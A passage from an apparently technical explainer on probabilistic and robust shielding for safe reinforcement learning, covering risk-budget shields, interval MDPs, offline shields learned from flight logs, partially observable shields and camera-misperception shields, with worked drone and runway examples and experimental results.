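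At that strict limit, the online shield allowed only slightly more of the agent's choices than the classical shield did. The difference was much larger in the drone grid with a limit of 0.2, where the online shield allowed 73 percent of choices and the classical shield allowed 16 percent. The additive δ-shield allowed 92 percent there. It also stayed within the limit, but its design does not guarantee this, as the power-management results show.

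Heck and colleagues added this version because the original δ-shield could not permit any risk in their tests. Every task had a policy with zero risk, so the shield blocked every risky action from the start, as it does in the four-move model. Each risk-free action leads to a state that also has a risk-free action, so the agent never takes a risk. The original δ-shield therefore behaved exactly like a classical shield for every value of δ, without the flexibility that probabilistic shields are meant to provide.

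The online shield used up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, compared with less than 14 for the simpler shields, and still made at least 700 decisions per second. The largest model had about 87,000 states. Longer episodes slow the shield down because it stores and compares whole histories.

### An agent that divides its own risk allowance

A year before this proof, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presented a shield that keeps total risk within a limit during and after training. The paper also proves that the agent can still find the best safe policy. This result does not contradict the 2026 theorem, though it seems to, because the agent in the 2025 paper gives the shield more information.

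They add a number $q$, the safety level, to every state. It is the highest probability of disaster that the agent may still incur, and it starts at the overall limit. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it must also choose a safety level for each state that could come next. If it picks a single action $a$, these levels have to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q(s') \;\le\; q(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \;\ge\; m(s')$$

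The probability-weighted average of the new levels cannot exceed the current level, and no new level can be lower than the unavoidable risk from its state. In the four-move model, the agent starts with a level of 0.1. If it takes B, the risk of disaster uses up the whole 0.1, so if the agent survives, its new level is 0 and it can't take B again. If it takes A, it keeps the 0.1 for later.

In the two-street model, the agent has to divide its allowance before the gust arrives. If it assigns a level of 1 to the left street, it must assign 0 to the right, so it may fly on in the left street but has to land in the right. It could also assign 0.5 to each and fly on with probability 0.5 in whichever street it enters. The total risk is at most 0.5 in every case.

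The impossibility proof covers shields that must work with any policy and receive only the history and the agent's proposed choice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues change the decision problem so that the agent commits in advance to how much risk it will take on each branch, information the shields in the proof don't receive. Heck and colleagues describe this approach as training policies "that account for their own safety budget", and distinguish it from shields that work with any policy. The two results are therefore compatible. But engineers can't simply attach Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield to a finished controller that proposes actions without safety levels.

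The extra choices also make learning harder. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that in most tasks, their shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent using the same learning algorithm. In two grids with lava, it took much longer because the direct route was too dangerous and it had to find a safer one. The shielded agent stayed within the limit in every task and clearly outperformed two methods based on cost constraints.

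The guarantee during training applies to each episode, so accidents can still add up. In the Pac-Man test, the agent's probability of being caught was limited to 0.01 per episode. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with at most 1,000 per episode, so there were at least 500 episodes. The agent could therefore be caught five times on average without exceeding the limit.

The usual method for calculating unavoidable risk approaches the true value from below, so stopping early would make a state look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute an upper bound instead, which removes this numerical error. They still assume that designers know all the probabilities relevant to safety, and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

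## Guarantees when the model is uncertain or the state is hidden

Könighofer and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to shielding, which is that its guarantees are "always relative to the world model". A shield offers no protection against a danger that its model of the environment leaves out. It can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

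Gusts might be more frequent than a drone's engineers believe, the drone might not know which cell it is in, or the map might be missing a crane. Jansen's later work deals with the first two problems, uncertain probabilities and hidden states, but it still relies on people to map obstacles such as the crane.

### Planning for the worst case within a range

A robust MDP replaces exact probabilities with sets of possible values. In an interval MDP, each set is a range, such as a 3 to 8 percent chance of a gust. In their survey, Suilen and colleagues describe a robust MDP as a game between the agent and an opponent called nature. The agent chooses an action, and nature chooses the probabilities from the allowed sets, always to the agent's disadvantage. If a policy stays within a risk limit against this opponent, it stays within the limit for every model the sets allow, including the true model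 if its probabilities lie in the sets.

Nature is weaker than the opponent in a classical shield, which can produce a gust whenever it likes. Nature can only make gusts as likely as the range permits. The risk of an action is then

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, m(s')$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the allowed probability distributions and $m(s')$ is the lowest worst-case risk that any policy can achieve from the next state.

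When the probabilities are given as ranges, this maximum is easy to find. Suppose a move ends in open air with probability 0.6 to 0.9, next to a wall with probability 0.05 to 0.3, or in a crash with probability 0.01 to 0.1. The risk from then on is 0 in open air and 0.2 next to the wall. The calculation starts with each outcome at its lowest probability, which leaves 0.34 to distribute. It then raises the probability of a crash to its limit of 0.1 and adds the remaining 0.25 to the probability of ending next to the wall, which reaches 0.3. The worst-case risk is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.16. PRISM and Storm can do this calculation for whole models.

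The method assumes that the probabilities for each state and action can vary within their ranges independently of the others, a property called rectangularity. This can exaggerate the danger. If a west wind threatens one street and an east wind threatens another, the two streets are never at their worst together, but the method can treat them as if they were. Linking the ranges would avoid this but make the computation harder.

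Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, learn the probability ranges from data. They start by assuming almost nothing, so every uncertain transition has a range from just above 0 to just below 1. Their program computes the best policy for the worst case and the performance to expect from it. If that isn't good enough, the agent gathers more data, the program updates the ranges, and the cycle repeats. The user can stop at any time and keep the latest policy.

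They offer two ways to update a range. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, to produce ranges that contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. It assumes that the environment doesn't change. The other starts from a prior guess, narrows the range when new data are consistent with it, and can widen the range when they aren't. This method suits a changing environment but doesn't provide a confidence level.

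### A shield from a fixed dataset

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use these ranges to build a shield without new exploration. In offline RL, the agent learns only from records of an earlier controller. For example, a company with years of drone flight logs might want a better controller without risking drones on test flights.

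Methods for safe policy improvement address part of this problem by looking for a policy that, with high probability, performs at least about as well as the old one. A common version keeps the old policy's behavior wherever the dataset has too few examples of an action. But "safe" here means only "not much worse than before", so if the old policy was dangerous, the new one may be too.

To add a limit on danger, Galesloot and colleagues first estimate each transition probability from the records. They then add a margin on both sides:

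$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/c)}{2N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the action appears in that state, and $c$ is the allowed chance that the range misses the true probability. They calculate $c$ by dividing the allowed chance of error for the whole model by the number of transitions. Their experiments allow a 10 percent chance of error overall, so for a model with 100 transitions, $c$ would be 0.001.

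The margin shrinks slowly, because halving it takes four times as much data. Suppose the logs show a gust on 5 percent of moves in each cell of the narrow street. If the true figure were exactly 5 percent, the risk of a crash would be 14.3 percent. The shield has to assume more:

| Recorded moves per cell | Margin | Highest gust probability | Worst-case risk of the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 24.5% | 57% |
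| 1,000 | 0.062 | 11.2% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 6.9% | 19% |

The shield permits an action if its worst-case risk is below the limit ε. In this paper, risk means the probability of failing to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. Galesloot and colleagues also apply the shield to the old controller, moving the probability of each blocked action to the permitted ones. Policy improvement then chooses only among permitted actions and falls back on the shielded old controller where data are scarce.

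They prove that, with the chosen confidence (90 percent for an error allowance of 10 percent), every permitted action also meets the limit in the true environment. This confidence concerns whether the dataset was representative, while ε concerns what happens after an action. This shield ignores past risk, as the earlier probabilistic shields do, so the proof doesn't limit the total risk of a run.

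Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks:

- randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, some of them traps
- Wet Chicken, where a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall
- Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes
- a small Pac-Man maze with two randomly moving ghosts and about 118,000 states.

They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported both the average result and the average of the worst ten runs. The shield helped most when data were scarce. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well. In Pac-Man, the average of the worst ten shielded runs beat the overall unshielded average at every dataset size. Some of this advantage probably comes from the extra information the shield uses about which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

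On Frozen Lake, small datasets produced a policy that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. In some benchmarks, more data made the shielded version of the old controller worse. As the ranges narrowed, more actions passed the fixed limit, including bad ones that the shield had previously blocked only because the ranges were wide. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen limits that worked well for small datasets and kept them for large ones.

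The proof assumes that the unsafe and target states are labeled, that the transition graph is known, and that every state has an action that meets the limit. The graph shows which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. If a state has no action that meets the limit, the software falls back on the least risky actions, but the guarantee no longer applies there.

The graph is the hardest assumption to replace with data. If none of a thousand recorded moves ended in a northerly gust, such gusts could be impossible or just rare.

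### Data from a simulator or from experience

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, June 2026), which Jansen did not co-author, lets engineers assume a minimum probability for any transition that exists instead of requiring them to know the graph. Suppose that minimum is 1 percent, and the lower ends of the probability ranges for all observed outcomes add up to 99.5 percent. An unseen outcome could then have a probability of at most 0.5 percent, which is below the minimum, so it is ruled out. The engineers still have to justify the 1 percent.

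The paper also limits total risk by extending the 2025 shield in which an agent divides its risk allowance among the possible next states. The expected risk must now stay within the allowance for every probability in the ranges. Suppose a drone has an allowance of 0.1 and will drift into either the left or the right street. If each street is known to have a probability of 0.5, the drone can reserve an allowance of 0.2 for the left street and none for the right. If the probability of the left street could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the drone has to plan for 0.6 and can reserve only 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17.

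Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that follows these rules stays within the limit for every model in the ranges. They also prove, under some further conditions, that for any policy that is safe throughout the ranges, the agent can find one that the shield permits and that earns nearly as much reward. If the ranges are learned from data, the safety guarantee holds in the true environment with the chosen confidence.

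They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives narrower ranges than Hoeffding's inequality for rare events. For 5 gusts in 100 moves and an error chance of 0.001, its upper limit on the gust probability is about 16 percent, compared with 24.5 percent from Hoeffding's inequality. But they need a simulator that can start in any state and try any action. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action.

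The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. With a small or moderate number of samples, shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact often exceeded the safety limit. The robust shields stayed within it, but in a slippery Pac-Man maze with too few samples, the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the assurance that small limits hold comes mainly from the proof.

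A drone that learns over a real city has no such simulator, so Brorholt and colleagues, in the August paper that Jansen co-wrote, collect data while the agent acts. The agent starts with a shield based on almost no data, and the program recomputes the ranges and the shield every 1,000 episodes. This approach needs a known graph and proves much less. By default, the program uses the ranges that can widen again, which carry no guarantee for a finite amount of data. It can also use ranges based on Hoeffding's inequality, but these sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

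The shield also doesn't control exploration. On 5 percent of steps, the agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones, so that a cautious shield can't stop it from gathering data. When Brorholt and colleagues confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. Allowing blocked actions is a practical compromise, but it is hard to accept if a single random action could destroy the drone.

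They ran each configuration 100 times, with a risk limit of 5 percent and a horizon of 100 steps. In a task with a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes without a shield and 3.9 percent with the adaptive shield. But the average reward with the adaptive shield was much lower, at 8.3, compared with 19.9 for a shield given the true probabilities and 30.4 for the unshielded agent.

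In an aircraft-avoidance task, the adaptive shield's final policy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, above the 5 percent limit. The shield rarely found an action that met the limit, so it mostly permitted the least risky ones. The agent also had plenty of data on its usual route, which made that route look safer than unexplored alternatives with wide uncertainty ranges. Planning for the worst case can therefore keep an agent on a mediocre route when a safer one exists.

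### When the agent cannot see the full state

The calculations so far assume that the shield has access to the current state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only observations, such as a noisy position reading. The usual response is to track a belief, which gives the probability of being in each state. There are infinitely many beliefs, and finding the policy with the highest expected reward is in general undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

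*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), which Jansen co-wrote, simplifies the problem by discarding the probabilities. Its shield tracks only the set of states that the agent could be in. After each action, the shield works out every state that could follow from any member of the set, then removes those that don't fit the new observation. It permits an action only if, from every set that could result, the agent can certainly avoid the bad states and eventually reach its target with probability 1.

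Suppose a drone in fog could be in either of two cells. In one cell, flying north is safe and flying east hits a building; in the other, the reverse is true. If the drone must choose one of these moves, neither is guaranteed to be safe, even though each cell has a safe move. The shield must therefore keep the drone out of this position or leave it an action that reveals which cell it is in. In one experiment, the agent could scan the whole grid instead of moving, and in one example it did so after the shield had blocked two of its moves.

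Dropping the probabilities makes the problem decidable, but in the worst case the computing time still grows exponentially with the size of the model. A model with 50 states has about $10^{15}$ possible sets of states. Carr and colleagues used solvers for logical constraints to compute each shield in their experiments within a few minutes. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can also identify only some of the safe actions, which makes it more cautious but still sound.

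This design gives strong protection against wrong probabilities because the shield doesn't use them and needs only the correct graph. If the sole requirement is to avoid bad states, the graph may even include transitions that never happen. These extra transitions make the shield more cautious, but a missing transition could make it unsafe.

Carr and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on six grid tasks, training each agent for 5,000 episodes. The table gives the number of unsafe episodes for one of the algorithms, REINFORCE, averaged over the six tasks.

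| Shield | Unsafe episodes during training | Unsafe episodes after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the last two cases, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. Gradual fading exposed the agent to occasional penalties for blocked actions while it still had most of the shield's protection. The agent learned to act almost as safely as it had with the shield, but five unsafe episodes are still too many where a crash is unacceptable. Giving the agent the set of possible states without a shield helped it learn faster but didn't make it safe.

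The shield also sped up learning in most tasks. In a maze of hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. The shield made little difference in a task where the agent had to evade a faster robot. Many of the actions the shield blocked there had only a tiny chance of causing a collision, so the unshielded agent rarely collided when it took them.

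### When a camera misclassifies what it sees

That weakness matters more with a neural network that processes camera images. Such a network may occasionally mistake almost any state for another, so the set of possible states can grow until no action is safe in all of them. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) reintroduce the probabilities in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They aren't part of Jansen's group, but they use the shield from Carr and colleagues as a baseline and address the vision problem that Könighofer and colleagues raised.

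The method assumes that engineers know how the system moves between states but not how often its vision network makes errors. It uses labeled images to count how often the network reports each observation in each true state, then converts the counts into ranges of probabilities with the Clopper–Pearson method. Because these probabilities are ranges, the shield tracks a range of beliefs about the current state rather than a single belief. It also uses a second shield, built as if the agent could see perfectly. An action is permitted only if the second shield would approve it with probability at least β under every belief in the range.

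In their worked example, the agent believes with probability 0.4 to 0.6 that it is in state 1 rather than state 2. It then receives an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible belief in state 1 is now

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

and the highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it when β is 0.5 and blocks it when β is 0.6. Exact ranges of beliefs become too complicated to track over many steps, so the shield uses a simpler and slightly larger range. This can block safe actions but preserves the guarantee.

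The guarantee weakens quickly with time. If the second shield's actions are certain to keep the system safe, as in the experiments, the probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is at least $\beta^H$. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, this bound is only 36 percent, though the actual safety rate can be much higher.

Scarbro and Mangal's main test used TaxiNet, a system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. When they set each shield to minimize failures, theirs failed in 25.5 percent of runs and got stuck, with every action blocked, in another 21.5 percent. A shield that treated the estimated error rates as exact failed in 35.5 percent and got stuck in 15.5 percent. The shield from Carr and colleagues blocked almost every run from the start, because no set of possible states had a safe plan.

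The full method was also practical only for the smaller models, which had 16 and 50 states. For those with 82 and 344 states, Scarbro and Mangal had to use a sampling shortcut without the same guarantee. The proof also requires the network's error rates on the runway to lie within the ranges measured from the labeled images. If fog or a dirty lens pushed the error rates outside those ranges, the proof would no longer apply.
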